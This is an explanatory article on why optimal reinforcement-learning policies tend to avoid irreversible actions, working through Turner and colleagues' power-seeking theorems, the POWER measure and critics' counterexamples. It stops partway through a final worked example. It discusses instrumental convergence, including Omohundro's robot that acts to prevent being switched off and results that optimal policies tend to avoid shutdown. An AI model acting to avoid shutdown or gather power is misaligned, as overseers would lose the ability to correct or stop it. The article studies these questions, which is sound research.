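# Why optimal reinforcement-learning policies can avoid irreversible actions without valuing reversibility

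## Reward, reachability and irreversible actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes a series of actions to maximize a total numerical reward. Designers choose what earns reward, and a long-standing worry is that the agent will disregard anything they leave out. For example, an agent rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking the furniture. Yet an agent that maximizes reward well will often avoid actions it cannot undo, even when the reward has no term for reversibility. This follows from a fact about maximization that can be proved in one line. It is harder to say how widely the fact applies, because the same description can be used for a result about one reward function, a result about most reward functions, and a finding about a trained system.

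### A building with a chute

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. For example, the states might be four places in a building where a wheeled robot can be: a landing, a passage, an office and a basement. The passage connects the landing to the office, and at every step the robot can stay where it is or roll to an adjoining place. From the landing it can also drop down a chute into the basement, which has no way out.

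A policy is a rule that fixes one action for each state. A reward function gives each state a number; let the office carry 1, the basement 0.5, and the landing and passage 0. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value. The value of a policy π from a starting state is then the discounted sum

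V^π(s₀) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected sum, if chance plays a part. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state. These are the definitions that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use in their mathematical study of what optimal policies have in common.

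From the landing, the robot's policies boil down to six distinct courses through the building, which we can call plans.

| Plan, starting on the landing | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the office and stay | 8.10 | 0.27 |
| Drop into the basement | 4.50 | 0.33 |
| Go to the office, then shuttle between office and passage | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Any of the three plans that keep to the landing and passage | 0 | 0 |

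At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy goes to the office. At γ = 0.4, the office is too far away to be worth the walk, so the optimal policy takes the chute. The optimal policy changes at γ = 0.5, even though the building and the reward stay the same.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of state y from state x as the highest expected value, over all policies, of γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. With γ_r = 0.9, the office has reachability 0.81 from the landing, and the landing has reachability 0 from the basement. With γ_r = 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and reachability is the probability of ever reaching y from x under the best policy.

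An action is irreversible if the agent can never return to the state it was in. A terminal state, such as the basement, is one where every action leaves the agent in that state. Entering a terminal state from elsewhere is always irreversible, but many irreversible actions lead to states from which the agent can still reach others. If the chute led to fifty connected rooms, the drop would still be irreversible, but the robot could reach more places than it could upstairs. An action can therefore be irreversible without reducing the agent's options, and the argument about maximization concerns options.

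### Why losing options never raises the optimum

Suppose somebody locks the office door. At γ = 0.9 two of the six plans disappear and the best that remains is worth 4.5, where the robot used to have 8.1. Suppose somebody welds the chute shut instead. One plan disappears and the optimal value stays at 8.1, because the robot was never going to use the chute. No deletion of this kind can push the figure up, since whichever plan comes out best afterwards was already available before. In symbols, if Π′ is a subset of the set of plans Π, then

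max over Π′ of V^π(s) ≤ max over Π of V^π(s),

with equality whenever at least one of the best plans survives.

An irreversible action removes some of the agent's own options. An optimal agent avoids this loss only when the lost options include its best plan. Dropping down the chute limits the robot to the one plan that ends in the basement, which lowers its discounted return by 3.6 at γ = 0.9. If the basement's reward were above 0.9, however, taking the chute would no longer lower the return, and the optimal policy would take it and permanently give up three of the four places.

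Every action commits the agent for at least one step, but a mistake can lose far more reward when it is irreversible. If the robot in the office wanders into the passage and comes straight back, it loses γ, which is less than one step's reward in the office. If it drops down the chute when it should have gone to the office, it loses γ(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ). This loss is 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and about 48.5 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Farsighted agents therefore lose the most from irreversible actions, provided those actions cut them off from the better reward.

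*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) applies the same inequality to an agent that gains options. The agent acts across several separate regions of a toy universe and picks the best strategy its resources permit. Extra resources only add to the strategies it can carry out, so they are "never detrimental", and they have positive value when the best strategy includes an action that requires them. The paper's first lemma states only that if the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and gathering resources there yields at least as much as it uses, then a strategy that gathers them does as well as one that leaves the region alone. These results concern only the agent's own options, which it can expand by stripping a region bare, an action that is effectively irreversible for anyone living there.

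The inequality assumes that deleting a plan does not change the consequences of the other plans. The deletions above satisfy this assumption because the MDP's transition probabilities stay fixed. The assumption can fail when agents observe one another. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an agent may miss good bargains if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its promises, so it may gain by visibly binding itself to them. He also notes that information never has negative value in the standard formal models, because an agent can ignore what it learns, but that these models assume others cannot see inside the agent.

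### Three readings of avoidance

"The agent avoids irreversible actions" can describe three quite different situations, and what would count as evidence differs with each.

Designers may have put reachability into the reward. Krakovna and colleagues subtract from the task reward a penalty for moving the world away from a comparison state, and one version of the penalty averages the loss of reachability over all states. A similar penalty for the shortsighted robot, with γ = 0.4, subtracts at every step β times the share of the four places that it could reach from the landing but now cannot. In the basement that share is three quarters. If β is above about 0.13, the chute is no longer optimal and the robot walks to the office. This agent values reversibility in the only sense in which a reward maximizer values anything, as you can see from its reward function.

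A reward function with no term for reversibility may still give an agent reason to avoid losing access to certain states. The farsighted robot stays off the chute only because the office yields more reward than the basement, and changing one number would end the avoidance. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that receives a reward of one for dying and zero otherwise, for which the optimal policy is to die immediately. Determining whether a particular reward function favors avoiding an irreversible action requires solving the decision problem for that function.

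Alternatively, avoidance may be optimal for most reward functions in a stated class. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. A patient enough robot starting on the landing ends up wherever the reward is largest, so it takes the chute in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove theorems of this kind for environments with the right symmetries, comparing the permutations of any given reward function. Such a count can support a prediction about an agent whose reward function we don't know, but it doesn't show what is optimal for a known reward function, which might be one of the six. The count also gives every arrangement equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rewards people actually write down are not chosen at random.

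Only the agent with the penalty values reversibility itself, while the others value reachable states only for the reward they can obtain there.

### Instrumental convergence and the side-effects problem

The idea that many goals lead to the same intermediate behaviour is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These included protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His standard example was a deliberately harmless robot built to play chess, which he describes in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference address. The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so any action that allows this scores very low by its own measure, and it will act to prevent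 being switched off.

Bostrom developed the argument into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves many human purposes. Likewise, an agent could place no final value on its own survival and still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, preserve itself to achieve what it does value.

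In an MDP, the off state is a terminal state. Omohundro's robot is therefore in the same position as the robot on the landing, with being switched off in place of the basement and the games it could still play in place of the office. The informal argument has a gap, because "a wide range of final goals" is a claim about how many reward functions favour staying on, and nobody can check it without specifying which reward functions to consider and how to count them. Sceptics have also objected that the whole worry comes from reading human motives into machines. Partly in response to that objection, Turner and colleagues studied the question, and they argue that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't require human-like instincts.

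An optimal policy can still have irreversible side effects. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task does not require and the reward function does not account for. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing in the shortest path. By default, the agent walks through the vase and breaks it. This irreversibly rules out every future with an intact vase, but it is optimal because the agent's best plan never needed one. The general tendency to keep options open therefore does not protect the vase under this reward.

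A flat ban on irreversible actions would not work either. Alongside the vase example, the same paper describes an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, so a rule that the starting state must always stay reachable would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward.

The two lines of research met in Turner's work. He had proposed an impact penalty that preserves an agent's ability to pursue randomly generated goals. It seemed to prevent damage that people would recognize as damage but, as he told AXRP, he had no formal explanation for why it should. He began working through small MDPs to find one, and realized that an explanation would also bear on instrumental convergence. This connection is a problem for anyone hoping that reward maximization alone will make agents cautious, because a reward that gives an agent reason to keep its options open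 also gives it reason to avoid shutdown. In the 2019 paper, an argument that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away appears on the same page as an argument that they tend to avoid shutdown.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the full state. They cautioned that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to carry over. Turner has since become much more critical of the framing. In a note added in May 2023 to an earlier post on the results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement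 learning. Reward is a signal for adjusting the policy during training, and whether the finished policy pursues that reward is a separate, empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, and looked for the same tendencies in a wider range of decision procedures.

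An appendix to the 2019 paper shows how much an agent's real options can differ from its theoretical ones. In its example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and must choose between two branches. The first branch leads to two final states, and half of the actions lead to each. The second leads to three final states, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the others lead to the third. The second branch offers more options in theory, but a learner that begins by acting at random will almost certainly never find the two states that each depend on a single action. For that learner, the first branch offers more options.

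The robot on the landing could go wrong in the same way. If it never reached the office during training, it has not learned that the walk there is worthwhile, so it may take the chute even though every optimal policy at γ = 0.9 avoids it. Or it might avoid the chute for a reason unrelated to the office, such as having seldom tried the chute and never learned what reward the basement gives.

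## A fork where one branch leads to more outcomes

In the building with the chute, a patient enough robot takes the chute under only 6 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards. That count doesn't cover impatient robots, which care more about the rewards they collect on the way, and it gives no reason to expect the same pattern in larger environments. A slightly different layout helps with both problems, because we can solve it for every discount rate with a few lines of algebra.

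A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a closet and stays there forever. If it goes right, it must pass through a hall without stopping and enter one of three rooms, A, B or C, where it stays forever. Going right is as irreversible as going left, because no route leads back to the fork, but it allows three lasting outcomes instead of one.

### How often right is the better choice

Let c be the closet's reward, h the hall's, and m the largest of the three rooms' rewards. The robot collects the fork's own reward either way, so we can ignore it. Going left pays c at every later step, which adds up to γc/(1 − γ). Going right pays γh for the hall and then γ²m/(1 − γ), since a robot that maximizes reward picks the best room. Dividing both totals by γ/(1 − γ) shows that right is optimal exactly when

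c ≤ (1 − γ)h + γm.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the hall and the best room, and the hall's weight shrinks as the robot becomes more patient.

Now draw every reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. For any fixed number y in that range, the chance that c is at most y is y itself. The weighted average always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on c, so the probability that right is optimal equals the mean of the weighted average. The mean of h is 1/2. The largest of three draws is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³, so its density is 3x² and its mean is 3/4. Therefore

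P(right is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This gives 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5, and 0.75 as γ approaches 1. (At γ = 0 every plan has the same value, so 0.5 is the limit as γ approaches 0.) A very impatient robot compares only the closet with the hall, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. For a very patient robot, the hall's reward hardly matters, and each of the four lasting outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right. If the hall had n rooms, the probability would be 1/2 + γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)). With one room, this is 0.5 for any γ, and with 99 rooms it approaches 0.99 as γ approaches 1.

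An optimal policy can still send the robot into the closet under a particular reward function. Suppose the closet gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the hall 0.5, and the rooms 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The best return from going right is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8, which is always below 0.9, so going left is optimal at every discount rate. At γ = 0.9, going left earns a discounted total of 8.1 after the fork, while going right earns at most 6.93.

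### Plans as lists of visits

The figure of 1/2 + γ/4 depends on the uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds whatever the rewards are, and they began by separating what the agent can do from what it gets for doing it. They describe each policy π by its visit distribution, a list with one entry per state that records how often the agent will be there, discounted for delay:

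f^{π,s}(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state at step t and e(x) is the list with a 1 for state x and a 0 for every other state. From the fork, the robot has four visit distributions:

- left: e(fork) + γ/(1 − γ) · e(closet)
- right, then room A: e(fork) + γ · e(hall) + γ²/(1 − γ) · e(A), and likewise for B and C.

The entries of each list sum to 1/(1 − γ), because every plan covers the same total discounted time. A plan's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by that state's reward, and the optimal value is the largest of these sums. A policy may also contain instructions that are never used, such as which room to choose in the hall when the robot goes left and never reaches it. Policies that differ only in such instructions have the same visit distribution, so counting visit distributions measures the agent's options better than counting policies.

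A distinct plan can still be dominated, which means that no combination of reward function and discount rate makes it strictly better than all the others. Removing dominated plans never changes the optimal value. In the building with the chute, shuttling between the office and the passage was dominated. If the office's reward is at least as high as the passage's, the robot does at least as well by staying in the office, and otherwise it does at least as well by staying in the passage. None of the four plans at the fork is dominated, because each is the only optimal plan when its final state has a reward of 1 and all other states have a reward of 0.

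### Rearranging the rewards

We now keep the building fixed and change which states get which rewards. A permutation φ of the states turns a reward function r into another, φ·r, with the same numbers in different places. The orbit of r is the set of all reward functions that these permutations produce. The fork has six states, so a reward function with six different numbers has 6! = 720 reward functions in its orbit.

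*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* lists a complete orbit for a choice between one outcome and a pair of outcomes. There are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Two of them assign the 10 to the single outcome, and the other four assign it to one of the pair.

Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to counts of this kind. "Right is optimal for most reward functions" means that every orbit contains at least as many reward functions for which only right is optimal as reward functions for which only left is. They compare this to a vote that right can tie but cannot lose. Every arrangement has equal weight, as in the count of 24.

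The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward. Each member of the orbit is then a probability distribution over reward functions, and permuting it changes which states receive which rewards. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and "most" becomes an ordinary inequality between two probabilities.

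### The proof by swapping

To show that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favor going right as favor going left, Turner and colleagues look for a copy of the left branch inside the right one. The right branch contains a copy if some permutation φ of the states turns every visit distribution available after going left into one available after going right. The permutation may only swap states in pairs or leave them in place. It moves a distribution's entries without changing their values, so if the rewards move with them, the copy earns the same under φ·r as the original earns under r.

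Suppose left is strictly better than right under some reward function r, and write best(right, r) for the highest return available after going right. Then

best(right, φ·r) ≥ best(left, r) > best(right, r) ≥ best(left, φ·r).

Right contains a copy of left's best plan, so right does at least as well under φ·r as left does under r. Swapping twice puts everything back, so the copy of any left plan also earns under r what the left plan earns under φ·r. Left therefore does no better under φ·r than right does under r. We supposed that left is strictly better than right under r, so right is strictly better than left under φ·r.

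Every reward function for which going left is optimal therefore has a partner for which going right is optimal. No two reward functions share a partner, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

As in the example of the locked office door, the proof uses the fact that adding plans to a set never lowers its maximum. Each reward function only assigns numbers to states, with no term for reachability, survival or the number of options. The extra outcomes on the right affect the result by adding to the set of plans over which the agent maximizes. Having three rooms matters only when we count over many reward functions, since different reward functions favour different rooms.

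### The result for every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 in the paper applies this argument to two actions a and a′ in a state s. Write F(s | a) for the visit distributions of policies that take action a in s. The proposition has two conditions:

- F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′).
- From s, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects).

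If both hold, then for every γ from 0 to 1,

P(s, a, γ) ≥_most P(s, a′, γ),

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal in s and ≥_most stands for the vote. For one known reward function this probability is simply 1 or 0. The second condition matters when there are further actions to choose from, because it keeps the swap from altering the competition that a and a′ both face. If a also offers some non-dominated plan that is not part of the copy, the vote does not always tie: for γ strictly between 0 and 1, some orbits give a strictly more votes.

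Turner gave an everyday example on the AXRP podcast. Before going shopping, you could phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say you never want to speak to them again. Every option you have after cutting off the friend has a counterpart after asking for a lift, but asking also leaves open the possibility of getting one. The argument requires one part of the environment to fit exactly inside another, a condition Turner called "pretty delicate".

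A single extra step is enough to make the fork fail the first condition. A robot that goes left reaches its final state in one step, so it visits only one state after the fork. A robot that goes right passes through the hall first, so every plan on the right visits two. Swapping states can't turn a list of visits with one state after the fork into a list with two.

Because of this failure, going left can be optimal more often than going right. For example, the rewards 0, 54, 72, 78, 80 and 81 can be distributed over the six states in 720 ways. At γ = 0.5, the robot compares the closet's reward with the average of the hall's reward and the best room's. The rewards are spaced so that one low reward outweighs any advantage among the higher ones, and a robot going right has to pass through the hall whatever its reward. Going right is optimal in 324 of the arrangements and going left in 396, even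 though going right is optimal 62.5% of the time under uniform rewards at the same discount rate.

Adding a hall on the left, so that the robot reaches the closet in two steps, fixes this. Swapping the two halls, and swapping the closet with room A, now places a copy of the left branch inside the right one. By the proposition, going right is then optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as going left, at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues' worked example also has an entry state on each side.

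| Discount rate | Original fork, uniform rewards | Original fork, rearranging 0, 54, 72, 78, 80, 81 | Halls on both sides, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Near 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

*Share of cases in which going right is optimal.*

### The result for average reward

As γ approaches 1, the hall's effect disappears and so does the difficulty. Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximize average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only the states that an agent keeps visiting matter. Turner and colleagues multiply each visit distribution by 1 − γ and let γ go to 1. The resulting recurrent state distributions, or RSDs, give the fraction of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. The fork has four RSDs: e(closet), e(A), e(B) and e(C).

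Let X and X′ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from the same state. The theorem requires that

- X contains a copy of X′, in the same sense as before, and
- no state that appears in X or X′ also appears in any other non-dominated RSD available to the agent.

Then

P(X, average) ≥_most P(X′, average),

where P(X, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in X. Here too, a non-dominated RSD in X beyond the copy means that X wins outright in some orbits. At the fork, X is the three rooms and X′ is the closet. Swapping the closet with room A provides the copy, and no other RSDs remain to violate the second condition. Only going right leads to the rooms, so the theorem settles which way the robot tends to turn.

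The theorem concerns where an average-optimal agent ends up, which may not determine its actions because it may have several routes there. To draw conclusions about actions, Turner and colleagues consider forks where two actions lead to sets of RSDs that don't overlap. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. They also expect the theorem to apply widely because environments tend to be regular. For example, three similar rooms give three matching sets of outcomes. A corollary applies the same reasoning to single states that an agent can occupy forever.

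The 2021 version of the theory showed that at least as many reward functions favour right as left, but did not settle whether having many suitable swaps makes this tendency stronger. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that it does. If n different permutations each turn every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and the results are all distinct, then at least n times as many reward functions favour right as left. At the fork, the closet can swap rewards with A, B or C. These three swaps move the highest reward to three different rooms, so the results are always distinct, and under average reward at least three times as many reward functions favour right as left. This matches the limit of 0.75 without assuming a uniform distribution. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes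 the general pattern that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

The theorem does not specify how patient the agent must be. If the closet gives a reward of 0.8, the hall 0 and the best room 0.9, going right is optimal only when the discount rate γ is at least 8/9, and γ would have to be higher if the rewards for the closet and the best room were closer. Each reward function has some discount rate beyond which its optimal policies stop changing, but that rate can be arbitrarily close to 1. Exact copies are also hard to find in environments with irregular randomness. Turner told AXRP he suspected that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but this was a conjecture.

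### POWER

The results so far rank actions. Turner and colleagues also wanted a measure for states, to capture the idea that an agent in some positions can do more than in others. Their measure, POWER, is the average over reward functions of the best return that the agent can get from a state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, explains the subtraction of R(s) as denying the agent credit for starting in a lucky state. The remaining rewards carry weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

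Rewards here are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A robot in the closet receives the closet's reward c at every later step, so its average reward is c and the closet's POWER is the mean of c, or 1/2. In a room where the robot can stay or go through a door to another room and stay there, it gets the larger of two rewards from the next step on. The larger of two draws is below x with probability x², so its density is 2x and its mean, the room's POWER, is 2/3. The hall has three lasting choices, so its POWER is 3/4.

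None of these values depends on γ. Going right at the fork always leads to more POWER than going left (3/4 versus 1/2), but for an impatient robot, going right is optimal only about half the time. One reason is that the hall's POWER excludes the reward of the hall itself, which is almost all that matters to an impatient robot. The other is that POWER is an average, so it depends on how much reward the best plan brings, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often one action beats the other.

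Optimal policies can be less likely to choose the action that leads to more POWER. Suppose a robot can step into a lounge, where it may stay or go on to a corridor, or step directly into the corridor, from which it must enter one of two bedrooms for good. For a farsighted robot, the lounge has POWER 3/4, since it gives access to three lasting outcomes, and the corridor has POWER 2/3. But the robot has no reason to pass through the lounge on its way to a bedroom, so it steps into the lounge only if the lounge has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues obtained these figures from a small example built to refute the suspicion that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. The example does not contradict the theorem about average reward, because the two actions lead to overlapping sets of outcomes.

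POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to the closet and 0 to everything else, the closet has POWER 1 and the hall has POWER 0. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER by the same vote over orbits. Part of Proposition 6.9 makes this comparison at every discount rate. If the plans after a contain a copy of the plans after a′, and the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions with bounded rewards.

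"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" favors POWER over an older measure called empowerment. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about after n steps. This requires choosing n, and in one of the paper's examples the result changes with whether n is even or odd. In another, empowerment rates two states equally even though only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a later reward independently.

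Harris computed POWER in small grids by sampling uniform reward functions and solving for the optimal policy under each. In a three-by-three grid, the centre had the most POWER. In a maze, a shortsighted agent had the most POWER at junctions throughout, while a farsighted agent's POWER was concentrated near the middle. These maps show relative differences, which can be tiny in absolute terms between neighbouring cells. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, stepping from the central cell to a neighbour lowers POWER by at most 0.01.

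That limit doesn't apply to an irreversible step, but such a step may still reduce POWER only slightly. For a farsighted robot, POWER at the fork is 4/5, the mean of the largest of four draws. Going right reduces it by 0.05, and going left reduces it by 0.30.

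## One-way streets and trees, where every step is irreversible

The robot at the fork had to give something up because it could not stay where it was. A critic of Turner and colleagues proposed an environment with five states in a row, where the agent can stay in any state indefinitely or move to the next one, but can never go back. The critic compared this to a car on a one-way street and treated the last state as equivalent to the agent being shut down.

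### Five parking spaces

The five states are like parking spaces on a one-way street, each with its own reward for every step the car spends there. The rewards are assumed to be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the rewards collected on the way stop mattering, so the best plan is to park for good in whichever remaining space has the highest reward. From space 1, all five spaces are equally likely to be the best, so staying put is optimal with probability 1/5. That probability is 1/4 from space 2, where four spaces remain, and it rises to 1 at space 5.

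| | Space 1 | Space 2 | Space 3 | Space 4 | Space 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces where the car can still park | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Staying is optimal, γ near 1 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Staying is optimal, γ = 0.9 | 25% | 29% | 35% | 50% | 100% |
| POWER, γ near 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Most reward functions therefore favour an irreversible step in each of the first three spaces, and space 4 is a tie. This doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways, and only 24 of them put the highest reward in space 1. It doesn't require great patience either, because moving on is better whenever the next space has a higher reward than the present one. So moving on is better at least half the time at any discount rate above 0.

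A patient car that starts in space 1 takes two irreversible steps on average. On a street with 100 spaces, it would take 49.5 on average and would stay in the first space under only 1% of reward functions.

POWER, the average over reward functions of the best attainable return, is highest at the start and falls with every step. In the paper's terms, an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Staying in space 1 therefore seeks more POWER than moving on, but it is suboptimal for four fifths of reward functions.

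POWER includes the value of options that are useless under a given reward function. Leaving space 1 lowers POWER from 5/6 to 4/5, a loss of 1/30. Under four fifths of reward functions, a patient car loses essentially nothing by leaving, because the best space is still ahead. Under the remaining fifth, the car has to take the second-best of the five spaces, which is worse by 1/6 on average. One fifth of 1/6 is 1/30, so the whole loss of POWER comes from the reward functions under which the car should have stayed.

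*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* makes a similar point about a state where the agent can wait or move to one of six terminal states. Waiting forever would preserve the most POWER, but it is rarely optimal for an agent that cares about the future. Turner compares this to money, which consumers gain in order to spend rather than accumulate forever, so he did not expect a theorem that agents always tend to gain or preserve POWER.

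### Turner's reply

The critic objected to the paper's scope. An earlier version of the abstract claimed that, for most prior beliefs about the reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. The one-way street is a simple environment that lacks those symmetries. The critic had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper and wanted a reasonably simple description of the environments that do have them, and a reason to care about those environments.

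Turner replied that the street was consistent with his results. The theorem about average reward is about where agents end up, and a car that maximizes average reward ends up in one of the first four spaces four times as often as in the last. If the last space represents shutdown, most reward functions favour avoiding it, even though most also favour moving towards it from each of the first three spaces.

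The same theorem applies to the first irreversible step. Parking in space 1 leads to one lasting outcome, while driving on leaves four possible, one for each space ahead. Those four outcomes include a copy of the outcome from parking in space 1, so driving on is optimal for at least as many reward functions as parking there.

Turner's link between seeking POWER and optimal actions requires outcomes that don't overlap, a condition he admitted the paper had not stated clearly at the time. On the street, the outcomes do overlap. A car that waits one step in space 1 can still reach all five spaces, and a car that moves on can still reach four of them. Waiting leads to more POWER, but the extra outcome helps only if the car should park in space 1.

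Turner said he focused on survival because a dead agent can't do anything else, so the condition holds automatically. That is true of outcomes in which the agent stays alive, but an agent that survives now may still be able to shut down later. In space 4, for example, waiting leaves both space 4 and space 5 available. The car has one lasting outcome in which it survives and one in which it doesn't, and each is optimal half the time. How strongly reward functions favour avoiding shutdown therefore depends on how many lasting alternatives are left.

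"Avoiding" a state can mean not entering it or not staying there. Turner and colleagues' corollary about single states concerns the second meaning: agents maximizing average reward tend not to stay in any given state. They give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. It will tend not to idle there, but it may well cross the spot on its way elsewhere. On the street, each space is the final stop for a fifth of reward functions, but the car enters space 2 under four fifths of them, space 3 under three fifths and space 4 under two fifths. The two figures agree only for space 5, because a car that enters it can't leave.

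### The tree

Matt MacDermott raised the possibility that if optimal policies tend to keep options open, they might also tend to avoid irreversible changes. He did so in a comment under Turner's post, also collected in *All of mattmacdermott's Comments + Replies*. Turner had assumed that seeking power is undesirable, so a proof that keeping options open tends to be optimal was bad news. MacDermott pointed out that the same proof would look like good news if one assumed instead that irreversible changes are undesirable.

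He argued that if Turner had presented the theorems this way, many readers would have felt reassured about corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He didn't claim that this optimistic version was better. He thought nobody should change their views too much because of the bare theorems, since two people with different views about AI might draw quite different conclusions from them.

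Turner answered with the example of a tree, in which the agent starts at the root, moves along branches it can't retrace, and stays forever at the leaf it reaches. Only the leaves carry reward. At each junction, most reward functions favour the branch with the most leaves, so the agent seems to preserve its options, even though every policy ends at a leaf with no options left. Turner agreed that people should be cautious about the results, but his reason was that the results focus on optimal policies.

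Suppose the root has two branches, one leading to a junction with five leaves and the other to a junction with three. All eight leaves are two steps away, so the discount rate doesn't affect which one is best. If the leaves have eight different rewards, and the highest is equally likely to be on any of them, the larger branch is optimal with probability 5/8, or in 25,200 of the 40,320 possible arrangements.

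With uniform rewards on the leaves and γ near 1, POWER is 8/9 at the root, 5/6 at the larger junction, 3/4 at the smaller one and 1/2 at any leaf. Moving from the root to the larger junction lowers POWER by about 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the smaller one. The next step lowers it by 0.33 from the larger junction, where the agent has more options to give up, and by 0.25 from the smaller one, so the total loss is the same. The agent takes exactly two irreversible steps whatever the reward function is, so its choice of branch can't be evidence that it avoids irreversible steps.

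The distance to the leaves also matters. Suppose the agent needs three steps to reach any of the five leaves on the larger branch, but only two to reach any of the three on the smaller branch. The larger branch is then better only if γ times its best reward exceeds the best reward on the smaller branch. For uniform rewards, the probability of this is 5γ³/8, which approaches 5/8 as γ approaches 1 but drops below one half when γ is less than about 0.93. At γ = 0.9, the smaller branch is better for most reward functions.

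When there are more than two branches, the one with the most leaves may also fall short of a majority. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner gives an example from noughts and crosses, where players can't take back moves. The agent plays against an opponent with a fixed way of replying. Its reward depends on the board, and the final board repeats forever once the game is over. In the example position, every move but one ends the game, and the remaining move can lead to five other final boards. For a farsighted agent, continuing the game is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each move that ends it is optimal for 10%. Together, the moves that end the game are optimal for the other 50%, so continuing does not have a majority.

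### A branch that the agent can retrace

MacDermott accepted the point about the tree but noted that irreversible decisions are unavoidable there. In a follow-up comment, he suggested letting the agent travel both ways along exactly one branch, with rewards placed anywhere. He expected this branch to be optimal for more reward functions than any other branch, though not necessarily for a majority of them. He thought this would be cause for optimism, because it would mean that optimal policies tend to avoid irreversible changes.

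A small version of the problem, with a root and three leaves, is easy to solve. The agent can stay at any leaf forever, but it can't wait at the root. It can return to the root from one leaf, the retraceable one, but not from the other two. The rewards are a at the retraceable leaf, b and c at the one-way leaves, and r at the root, all independent and uniform from 0 to 1.

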